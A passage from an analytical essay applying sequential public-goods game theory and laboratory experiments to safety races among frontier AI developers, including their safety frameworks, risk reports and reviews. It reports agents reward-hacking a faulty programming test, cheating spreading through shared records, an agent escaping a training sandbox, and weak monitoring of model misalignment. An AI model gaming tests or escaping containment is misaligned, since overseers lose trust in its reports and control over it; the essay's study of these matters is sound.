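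Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information about capabilities is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In one of their examples, it becomes riskier above a decisiveness of about 6. Below that level, public information mainly lets a state that is far behind see that racing is hopeless. They cite the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the US raced to catch up. By 1961 the US had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. So anyone arguing for keeping AI companies' progress secret has to show that small leads in AI are close to decisive, and the evidence on that is mixed.

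They also examine races in which the loser's safety counts as well as the winner's, which is closer to several AI companies running powerful models at once. The risk goes up because each state keeps a smaller part of the benefit of its own precautions, the same free-rider problem as in the linear game. If neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, giving both states' safety equal weight lowers the safety level each chooses by up to 45%.

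Another group of models lets developers promise to act safely. In the baseline version, from *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers give up some of their payoff and move more slowly, while unsafe developers risk losing what they have gained. Only the developer that takes the risk bears it, so the model leaves out the harm to rivals that makes safety a shared good. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) lets two developers agree to act safely and penalises one that breaks the agreement by slowing it down. In the paper's simulations, these commitments increase safe behaviour where it benefits developers as a group, without discouraging faster development where the risk is low.

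The commitments are voluntary only in that nobody has to join. Once two developers have agreed, the other party or an institution punishes violations, and Han and colleagues suggest legal contracts to secure compliance. Cheaters appear in the simulations when peer punishment reduces the punisher's payoff as much as the offender's. The paper is therefore evidence for agreements with penalties, but it does not support the idea that developers will contribute without enforcement.

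Experimental evidence on such races is still limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Participants did not behave significantly more safely when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%. They chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These patterns come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their preregistered predictions failed. The risk again fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment does not measure how much people will give up for safety that benefits a rival.

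## Comparing the prediction with how people and AI agents behave

Nobody knows precisely what return AI developers get on safety work, but in a laboratory the experimenter sets the return, the number of players and how much of the record each player sees. Three experiments have tested Gallice and Monzón's result directly, with students playing for small sums. Many students contributed where the theory predicts that nobody would, and many defected where it allows everyone to contribute.

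### The strategy method

All three experiments use the strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1967. Before seeing what earlier players did, participants state what they would do in every situation they might face. With a window of two, someone in third place or later says separately whether they would contribute if neither, one or both of the last two players had contributed. The computer then goes through the players in order, picks the answer that applies at each place and calculates the payments.

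The method shows how people respond to a defection even if defections are rare. It also keeps people unsure of their position in the sequence. Riyanto and colleagues point out that people who decide one after another in real time can guess how late they are from how long they have waited.

The strategy method asks people how they would respond to hypothetical moves, and they may react more calmly to an imagined defection than to a real one. In a 2025 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the same 85 students cooperated in 43.2% of decisions under the strategy method and 45.9% when they moved in a real sequence, a difference that could be due to chance.

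### Four players and a return of 3

Anwar and Georgalos ran their experiment at Lancaster University in February 2023. The 96 students played ten rounds in groups of four, with new groups drawn at random each round. In each round a participant had ten tokens, worth 50p each, and put either all or none of them into a common project with a return of 3. Two sets of 32 students did not know their place in the order. One set saw the total that the previous two players gave, and the other saw only the previous player's move. The remaining 32 students knew their place and saw the previous two players' total. The theory allows full contribution when players do not know their place and predicts none when they do.

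| What participants knew | Contributed after a record with no defections | Average over all answers, out of 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last two moves, place unknown | 82% | 6.8 |
| Last move, place unknown | 82% | 7.2 |
| Last two moves, place known | 74% | 5.8 |

Participants contributed less when they knew their place in the sequence, as predicted. After a record with no defections, 84% of those in first place contributed, 74% in second, 78% in third and 60% in last. Most last players contributed even though they knew they could influence nobody and gave up 2.5 tokens by doing so. The result is better described as a moderate decline than as support for the prediction that contributions unravel, which is how Anwar and Georgalos treat it.

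Participants also punished defection less than the strict rule requires. With a window of two, 27.5% of those in third or fourth place would contribute after seeing two defections. After seeing exactly one contribution, 78% would contribute, although this figure includes players in second place, whose only predecessor had contributed. A lone defector in this experiment therefore lost much less than the theory assumes.

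With a window of one, the theory predicts forgiveness 52.8% of the time, and participants contributed after a defection in 130 of 240 cases, or 54%. These rates are close, but a group can reach the same average without anyone choosing at random.

Anwar and Georgalos assumed that each participant followed one of four rules, apart from occasional mistakes, and estimated how many followed each. Free-riders never contribute, and altruists always do. Conditional cooperators contribute if they are first or if they see at least one contribution. The fourth type follows Gallice and Monzón's equilibrium.

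| Type | Last two moves, place unknown | Last move, place unknown | Last two moves, place known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the theory | 18% | 26% | 26% |
| Conditional cooperator | 44% | 24% | 67% |
| Altruist | 32% | 41% | 7% |
| Free-rider | 6% | 9% | counted with the theory type |

Anwar and Georgalos summarise these estimates as showing that about 25% of participants fit the theory. This is slightly generous because the theory predicts that players who know their place never contribute, so in that case a theory type and a free-rider behave identically. The most direct test of the strict rule is the window of two with unknown places, where the share is 18% (95% confidence interval 2% to 34%).

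The estimates also explain the 54% forgiveness rate. Altruists, who contribute regardless of what they see, account for about 41 percentage points, and theory types who forgive half the time would supply the other 14 or so. A self-interested player doesn't need to distinguish between the two types, because the loss from defecting depends only on others' average forgiveness rate. The close match with the prediction is therefore no evidence that people reason the way players do in the model.

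### Eight players and returns of 3 and 5

Riyanto and colleagues recruited 288 students at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The students played in groups of eight for 40 rounds, and each held every place in the order five times. The larger groups allowed a much wider range of windows.

| What participants could see | Return | Contributors in the best equilibrium | Contributors observed, on average |
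|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | significantly fewer than with visible moves |
| Last two moves | 5 | 8 | about 5 |
| Last five moves | 5 | 8 | about 5 |
| All earlier moves, place known | 5 | 0 | about 5 |
| Last two moves | 3 | 8 | about 3 |
| Last five moves | 3 | 0 | about 3 |

Contributions were clearly higher when moves were visible, but the length of the window made no measurable difference. This is consistent with the theory at a return of 5. At a return of 3, the theory predicts that contributions disappear with the longer window, but they stayed at about three out of eight.

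The return had a large effect, but the pattern did not match the threshold. With a window of two, both returns are high enough for full contribution, yet two more players contributed at a return of 5 than at 3. Doubts about the other players could explain this. At a return of 3, someone who has seen two contributions and does not know their place should contribute only if they are at least two-thirds sure that later players will follow the strict rule. At a return of 5, they need to be only about 24% sure. But doubt cannot be the whole explanation, because at a return of 3 just as many players contributed with a window of five as with a window of two, although with a window of five contributing would not be worthwhile even for someone completely sure of the later players.

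The answers to individual situations show the same pattern. When the record showed no defections, about 80% of participants contributed at a return of 5 and about 60% at a return of 3, however long the window was. The share who contributed fell gradually as the number of visible defections rose. When nearly everyone in a long window had contributed, most participants did too, although under the strict rule they would all have defected.

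Position uncertainty may have helped keep contributions steady, which the averages don't show. When participants moved simultaneously, contributions fell steeply over the first 15 rounds. They also fell at first when participants knew their positions. When participants didn't know their positions, contributions hardly declined over the 40 rounds and varied less from round to round.

### Why the two studies disagree about known positions

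In both experiments, many people contributed even when they knew their position in the sequence. Anwar and Georgalos found that hiding positions increased contributions, but Riyanto and colleagues did not.

Riyanto and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to group size. In a group of four, the third player has only one successor, so players who know their place soon run out of others to influence. This happens later in their groups of eight, where participants in the second half of the order kept contributing at rates of at least 40%. The loss from contributing does not explain the result, because it was larger in the groups of eight. With a return of 5 among eight players, a contributor loses 37.5% of its token after counting its own share of the benefit, compared with 25% in the four-player experiment.

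Anwar and Georgalos kept the window at two and changed only whether participants knew their place, whereas in the eight-player experiment, those who knew their place also saw every earlier move. If a complete record encourages reciprocity while knowing one's place encourages free-riding, the two effects could cancel out.

Another possible reason is that Riyanto and colleagues kept the same eight people together for all 40 rounds. They argue that reputation can have played little part because participants could not identify one another. But participants could still respond to a disappointing round by contributing less in the next one, without knowing who had defected. Someone in the last position might therefore contribute to encourage others to contribute in later rounds, a motive that a one-shot theory leaves out. Anwar and Georgalos reduced this motive by drawing new groups each round.

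Neither result is precise. The difference between 82% and 74% comes from only 32 participants in each condition, and the statistical test treats their repeated decisions as independent. The eight-player experiment had 36 groups across six conditions, too few to rule out a modest benefit from hiding players' places in the sequence. The four-player design isolates the effect better, so its estimate of about eight percentage points is more useful for a small field such as frontier AI. That effect is much smaller than the jump from no contributions to full contribution that the theory predicts.

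An earlier experiment found the opposite. *Cooperation in a sequential dilemma game* (Vyrastekova and Funaki, 2018) tested a related theory by Nishihara, in which players do not know their place in the order and learn only whether anyone before them has defected. Participants cooperated more often when they knew the order, even though cooperation was then no longer an equilibrium. Together, the three comparisons give little reason to expect hiding the order to reliably raise contributions.

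### Much less cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma

In a 2025 experiment, Anwar and colleagues put students from the same university in groups of five, with a window of two. In each pairwise encounter, two cooperators earned 500 tokens each, and two defectors earned 100 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 600 and the cooperator earned 50.

These payoffs barely satisfy Gallice and Monzón's condition. If everyone follows the strict rule, a player who doesn't know their place in the sequence earns 2,000 tokens by cooperating after two cooperative moves, and an average of 1,900 by defecting. A player who fears that later players will defect regardless needs to be about 78% sure that they will follow the rule for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff.

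Players cooperated 44% of the time when they saw no cooperators, 38.8% when they saw one and 37.6% when they saw two. The 44% includes players in first place, who had no earlier decisions to see and cooperated 53% of the time. Among players in third place or later, the rate was 41% for those who saw no cooperators and 37% for those who saw one. The paper's breakdown by place gives 44.1% for those who saw two, which conflicts with its total of 37.6% for the same decisions. None of the differences in cooperation between these records was statistically significant. If later players do not respond to what they see, cooperating does not influence them, and a self-interested player should defect.

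Anwar and colleagues classed 48% of the students as free-riders, 27.6% as following the theory, and 10% as caring about other players' earnings as well as their own. The remaining 14.5% were altruists or fitted no type clearly. The 27.6% is not strong support for the theory, because if that many people had followed the strict rule, cooperation should have risen with the record, and it did not. The 10% may have masked some of the effect, because their estimated preferences oddly imply that they defect after seeing full cooperation.

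Free-riding was rare in the public goods game but common in the prisoner's dilemma. Chance may have played a part because the samples were different, but a lone cooperator also lost a much larger share of their earnings in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who cooperates while the others all defect earns 200 tokens instead of 400 in that game, while a lone contributor in the four-player public goods game ends the round with 7.5 tokens instead of 10. Even if everyone else cooperates, cooperating lowers a player's earnings by 17% in the prisoner's dilemma and by 8% in the public goods game.

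Delaying an AI model while rivals release theirs is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the public goods experiments, so the results of those experiments are too optimistic a guide to whether companies will delay.

### Influencing later players and returning a favour

People who contribute in sequence may do so for strategic influence, because they expect later players to respond, or out of reciprocity, because earlier players contributed and they want to do their part. Gallice and Monzón's theory uses only strategic influence. A player who knows it is last has no one left to influence in that round, so its contribution must come from reciprocity, altruism or, in a fixed group, concern for later rounds.

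*Does contributing sequentially increase the level of cooperation in public good games?* (Masclet and Willinger, 2006) separated the motives by varying whether contributions were visible. The 252 students, in Rennes and Montpellier, played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four or eight. Each could give up to ten tokens, and every token given returned half a token to each group member. In the sequential games, everyone knew their position in the order, but only some participants could see what earlier players had given.

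| Average tokens given | First of four | Last of four | First of eight | Last of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier contributions visible | 6.4 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Earlier contributions hidden | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

First movers gave about the same as last movers when nobody could see their contribution, but in groups of four they gave 2.4 tokens more when later players could see it. Visibility cannot change how generous a person is towards the group, so most of the extra giving was probably an attempt to influence later players, which economists call leading by example. Consistent with the theory, contributions were no higher when players moved in sequence without visibility than when they moved simultaneously.

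Leading by example increased later contributions, but not by enough to cover the leader's loss. An extra token from earlier players was associated with about 0.27 more from the next player in groups of four, and 0.17 more in groups of eight. Since a token returned only half a token to its giver, later players together had to add one more token for the leader to break even. On these estimates, they would have added at most about 0.6.

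A similar calculation for Anwar and Georgalos's experiment gives a similar answer. With four players and a return of 3, a contribution must lead to 1.33 contributions, counting itself, for the contributor to break even. In the window-of-one condition, 82% of players contributed after a contribution and 54% after a defection, so contributing raised the next player's probability of contributing by 28 percentage points and that of the player after that by about 8. Averaged over places two to four, a contribution led to about 1.2 contributions, counting itself, and the contributor got back roughly 91% of what they put in. Players in first place roughly broke even.

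Many participants contributed more than self-interest would justify, given how the others behaved. They may have overestimated their influence or wanted the group to do well. A high level of contributions therefore does not show that contributing is in a player's self-interest. A self-interested player's incentive to contribute depends on how far the contribution rate drops after a defection, and altruists weaken that incentive because they contribute whatever the player does.

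Reciprocity gives a different reason to limit what people see. In *See No Evil*, Steiger and Zultan (2011) compared teams whose members could see none, some or all of the earlier decisions. Visibility encouraged early movers to set an example, but it let early defections discourage everyone who moved later. In a social dilemma, showing only some decisions produced more cooperation among early movers than showing none, and more among late movers than showing all. Partial visibility hides old defections, which helps whether or not people know their position in the sequence. Riyanto and colleagues found no such benefit from a shorter window, so the effect may depend on how often early players defect.

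### Which motive could hold for companies

The people who run AI companies may well value fairness, and some may want to reward a rival for behaving responsibly. But they spend investors' money and compete for customers, and a colleague or board member can object to a contribution that helps competitors. Participants in these experiments did not have to justify their decisions to anyone.

Anwar and Georgalos cite several studies in which students behaved less generously than professionals or the general population, or about the same. These comparisons suggest that students are reasonably typical of other people and that older adults would not have contributed less in the same experiment. They don't show how executives behave when they decide for a company, with large sums at stake and analysts to estimate what each choice will cost.

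Influence is a more natural motive for a company, since it requires only self-interest and an expectation that rivals will respond. But in the public goods experiments, much of the response came from conditional cooperators. Companies without a taste for reciprocity would have to respond out of self-interest, because in the theory it is in their interest to defect after a defection. Relatively few students behaved that way. Companies might do so more consistently, because they have more time and expertise to work out their incentives, but then they would also be more likely to stop contributing where, according to the theory, contributing is not in their interest.

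In the laboratory, students kept contributing even when the return was below the threshold for the window, and even when they knew they were last. This is the most encouraging finding, but it is risky to apply to AI developers, because the students may have acted out of reciprocity or generosity, which a developer cannot count on from its rivals. The threshold is still a sensible minimum return for companies, even though it predicts students' behaviour badly.

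Repeated contact could give companies a more self-interested reason to reciprocate. *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games* compares simultaneous and sequential moves in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can be an equilibrium under the same conditions in both, but with intermediate incentives, moving in sequence raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points among experienced participants. With very weak or very strong incentives, the order made little difference. When moves are sequential, the second mover knows what the first has done in that round. Companies that interact repeatedly may benefit from visible, sequential moves for this reason, even if hiding their place in the order has no effect.

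### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have also put language models into public goods games. Unlike developers, these agents have no investors or market share to lose, and their choices depend on their training and instructions, so the results cannot show what an AI company would do. The agents are also not reliable substitutes for human participants. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eight of eleven models made first-round contributions close to those of people, but none did by the final round. Human contributions usually decline over repeated rounds, whereas seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the start and only one contributed less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, reports free-riding by models trained to reason at length. Its game had 15 rounds, and seven agents chose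 between institutions and could see one another's contributions and sanctions.

*Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to Gallice and Monzón's setting. Three small language models worked on a task in turn, each seeing either the previous model's output or all earlier outputs. With only the previous output visible, they did better on a test of general knowledge (75% correct against 69%) but worse on a programming test (67% against 74%). These scores measure the quality of the final answer, not willingness to give something up for others. Liang and colleagues also changed the payoffs, adding a reward for each model's own work and a penalty for all if the task failed, so that making an effort became the only equilibrium. The study therefore tests a designed incentive and provides little evidence about voluntary contribution.

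Evidence on how bad behaviour spreads is more recent and much more extensive. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that contained a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade the trick needed to pass it. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

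This resembles the strict rule, under which one visible defection leads to many more, but the cause is different. Vaid's agents inferred from an accepted cheat that cheating was allowed, and they could imitate its working code. They were not withdrawing contributions to punish anyone. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in some conditions. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. These rates may not apply to other work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test.

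## Reading the record of frontier AI developers

In the laboratory, each student saw an exact count of earlier contributions. AI developers have to estimate that count from what their rivals publish, and those rivals choose most of what they publish.

### What a developer can see

Developers can most easily find a rival's frontier safety framework, its published policy on which safeguards it will apply at which level of model capability. According to the industry body Frontier Model Forum, developers use these frameworks to name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. System cards, which companies publish with new models, report test results for a particular model and are better evidence of what a company has done than a framework, which states what it intends to do.

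Anthropic also publishes risk reports. In the July 2026 edition of its framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it promises one every three to six months. Each report may describe Anthropic's position up to 30 days before publication, so a rival waiting for the next one may be relying on information that is seven months old. Anthropic also promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it concludes that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its Mythos 5 model and another identified only as "Model 2".

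Developers sometimes disclose incidents too. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Rivals learn of the failure and the pause, but they have to take the company's word for how much the pause hurt its competitive position.

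The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, condenses such evidence into letter grades in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, its panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no other company did better than a D. An index makes it easier to see what rivals are doing, which matters because a developer may not put much effort into checking. But the grades depend partly on disclosure, so a company that does good safety work and publishes nothing about it will score badly, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more about work it was already doing.

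### What stays hidden

Spending is mostly secret. Anthropic's estimate for eight days in July is a rare exception. Rivals also know little about how a company uses its unreleased models and often cannot see the evidence behind its safety claims.

A review by METR shows how much the missing evidence can matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

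A rival that read only the public report would therefore have given Anthropic too much credit for its monitoring. The rival can correct this with almost no effort by reading the review, although it still cannot examine the examples for itself.

Such corrections depend on the reviewers' terms. Anthropic could veto this review or redact any part of it, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions. Even an unused veto weakens the record, because when a review is missing, rivals cannot tell whether the company blocked it or nobody wrote one. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material.

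That second review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

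The difference between "not yet two" and "roughly two" matters to rivals because some of Anthropic's promises apply only to models it classes as highly capable. One of the two tests for that class is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, with automation plausibly the main cause. A rival that cannot see how close Anthropic is to that threshold cannot tell when those promises begin to apply.

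Outside review of these reports is recent. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial version, released in October 2025 with an independent review by METR. When Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk from its models automating research was very low, METR replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic's current policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and contains redactions that would prevent readers from judging its conclusions themselves.

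### The order of moves since 2023

The dates of public moves are much easier to establish than what happened inside the companies.

| Date | Move | Nearby government summit |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Bletchley Park, November 2023 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Bletchley Park, the month before |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Seoul, four days later |
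| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | Seoul |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, xAI publishes a draft and Google DeepMind revises its own | Paris, the same month |
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its framework | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy | New Delhi, the week before |
| November 2026 | Ten companies sign the Paris Call | None |

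In the first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments similarly agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but several missed that deadline.

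The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, commits its signatories to less. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. They could in principle treat Google and Meta as known holdouts and continue without them, but the terms are so loose that it would be hard to establish that a signatory had defected.

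The table also makes each move look simpler than it was. Anthropic had issued nine editions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year, and many both added and removed safeguards. In October 2024 it introduced a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, but it also lengthened one of the intervals that trigger a comprehensive assessment from three months to six. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 it began requiring itself to disclose every redaction in a public risk report, but guaranteed fewer employees an unredacted copy. A rival classifying these editions as contributions or defections would have to decide which changes mattered most, and two rivals could easily disagree.

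### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

All three of the earliest frameworks now include clauses about other developers. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind described the safety of frontier AI as a global public good and warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

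Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), released in February, separates what the company would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the July edition, Anthropic explains that the change was "driven by a collective action problem" and that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". An appendix sets out three situations in which rivals' conduct would commit Anthropic to doing more.

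| Rule | Starting position | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Contribute | Any visible defection ends contributions |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Keep the required safeguards | A confirmed lapse by a rival allows weaker safeguards, still stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, if clearly ahead | No commitment to the industry-wide standard | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model commits it to delay as needed to contain the risk |
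| Anthropic, if rivals are safe | No commitment to the industry-wide standard | Strong evidence that all rivals with highly capable models can contain the risk commits it to match them, with delay if needed |
| Anthropic, if one rival improves | Keep existing safeguards | Strong evidence of a better safeguard at comparable cost commits it to a significant effort to match, but not necessarily to delay |

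OpenAI's clause is the closest to the strict rule because it starts from contribution and responds to a defection that the company can confirm. But its response is milder, which weakens the deterrent. With six developers, a return of 3 and a window of two, a developer with a full window is followed by 1.5 others on average. If they would respond to its defection by cutting their contributions by a fraction w instead of stopping, it gains 0.75w − 0.5 by contributing. The others must therefore be ready to cut by at least two-thirds to deter it from defecting. A company that promises to stay safer than the defector and not to add meaningfully to the risk may not be willing to cut that much.

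Under its clause for the case where rivals are safe, Anthropic commits to the higher standard only after strong evidence that the others already meet it. If six closely matched developers all adopted that clause, each could wait for the other five without breaking its promise. When one developer is clearly ahead, the clause for that case solves the problem, but Anthropic's commitment under it lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

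Hidden information also has the opposite effect from that in the theory. In Gallice and Monzón's model, developers contribute because they do not know their place in the order. Anthropic's commitment to delay applies only if the company knows a good deal about its place, including whether any rival will soon have a highly capable model. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell and would have to use its judgement.

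Anthropic's reason for the 2026 rewrite also departs from the strict rule. It worried that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, but it said this situation had "not yet arisen". So it dropped a promise because it expected others to defect, rather than because it had seen them defect, much as a player does when reasoning backwards from the last move. Anthropic keeps the option of pausing in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

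In the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee points out that earlier editions of the policy already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The employee concedes, however, that readers could easily think the commitments were binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the rewrite as the abandonment of many commitments and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. If a developer can revise its own framework, the promises in it are less reliable for rivals than they look.

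### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models' capabilities. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. OpenAI's leaders took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind and that the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. As Constantin notes, they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

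OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity, or lower "loss" on a closely related scale, means better prediction. Developers can measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

A common measure would make the record easier to interpret. If a developer stops at an agreed number, its rivals know what would count as a contribution or a defection, and they no longer have to guess whether it delayed a model for safety reasons or because of engineering trouble.

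Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it misses everything a model learns in the second stage. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

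| Models | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was the more capable model. A developer could therefore respect such a limit and still advance the frontier.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. The company would give up almost nothing, and its defection would look like a contribution. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some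 recent incidents. If he is right, a developer that complied with the limit could leave its rivals less safe, and its restraint would add little to the shared good.

He would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but much harder for an outsider to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work it took to assess the pace of progress at one company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near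 1.3 or 3 times. If a shared limit allowed no more than a doubling, that range would be too wide to show whether a developer was complying.

Limits on computing power face a similar problem of definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to separate work that advances AI from other uses of a company's computers. They would rather count some harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work. This makes it harder to hide a defection but makes complying more burdensome, because some safety work would use up a company's allowance. Rivals that applied the definition differently could also mistake the company's safety work for a breach.

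Published loss curves would allow developers to agree on a capability limit, but they would also help developers work out their place in the order of moves. A limit restricts the leading developer first and the others only when they catch up, so developers move in order of capability. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

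### Did later companies follow earlier ones?

For a self-interested developer, what matters is whether rivals contribute more after it contributes than they would have done otherwise.

Anthropic's example probably influenced what other developers wrote in their safety frameworks more than when they published them. Within 17 months of Anthropic's first edition, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had each published a framework, and these resemble Anthropic's in content. Anthropic intended something like this, since it wants its approach to managing risk to be "exportable". But most of the companies published close to a summit. The British government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the meeting at Bletchley Park, and the companies that published in February 2025 had promised at Seoul to do so by then. They might have published on the same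 dates if Anthropic had never written a policy.

The exchange of loss curves is better evidence. OpenAI published its figures in late November, and Anthropic published its own within two weeks, with no summit or deadline to explain the timing. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". In the example with six developers and a return of 3, a contributor breaks even if its move brings in one further contribution. OpenAI's move apparently did so here, though this is only one case and the contribution was information that both companies already had. Public comment may also have influenced Anthropic, since Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had thanked OpenAI for the figures and remarked that it had shared more than Anthropic.

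Developers give up much more when they pause, and the evidence that they follow each other in pausing is weak. When OpenAI stopped some of its training after the July breach, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI paused again in September. Anthropic did not announce a delay until 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

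Amodei's main reasons for the delay were to protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. He said no specific security incident had prompted the delay. Better protection against theft benefits Anthropic directly, so part of the delay may be in the company's own interest. OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits hours later, too soon for either company to have planned its announcement in response to the other's, so they acted more like two members of a group than like a leader and a follower.

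Retreats have not spread as the strict rule predicts either. Under that rule, Anthropic's rivals would have stopped contributing after it dropped its unconditional promise in February 2026, but OpenAI paused its training twice that year. This is only weak evidence against the rule, because Anthropic had changed a written policy without necessarily doing less, and OpenAI had suffered breaches that gave it its own reasons to pause.

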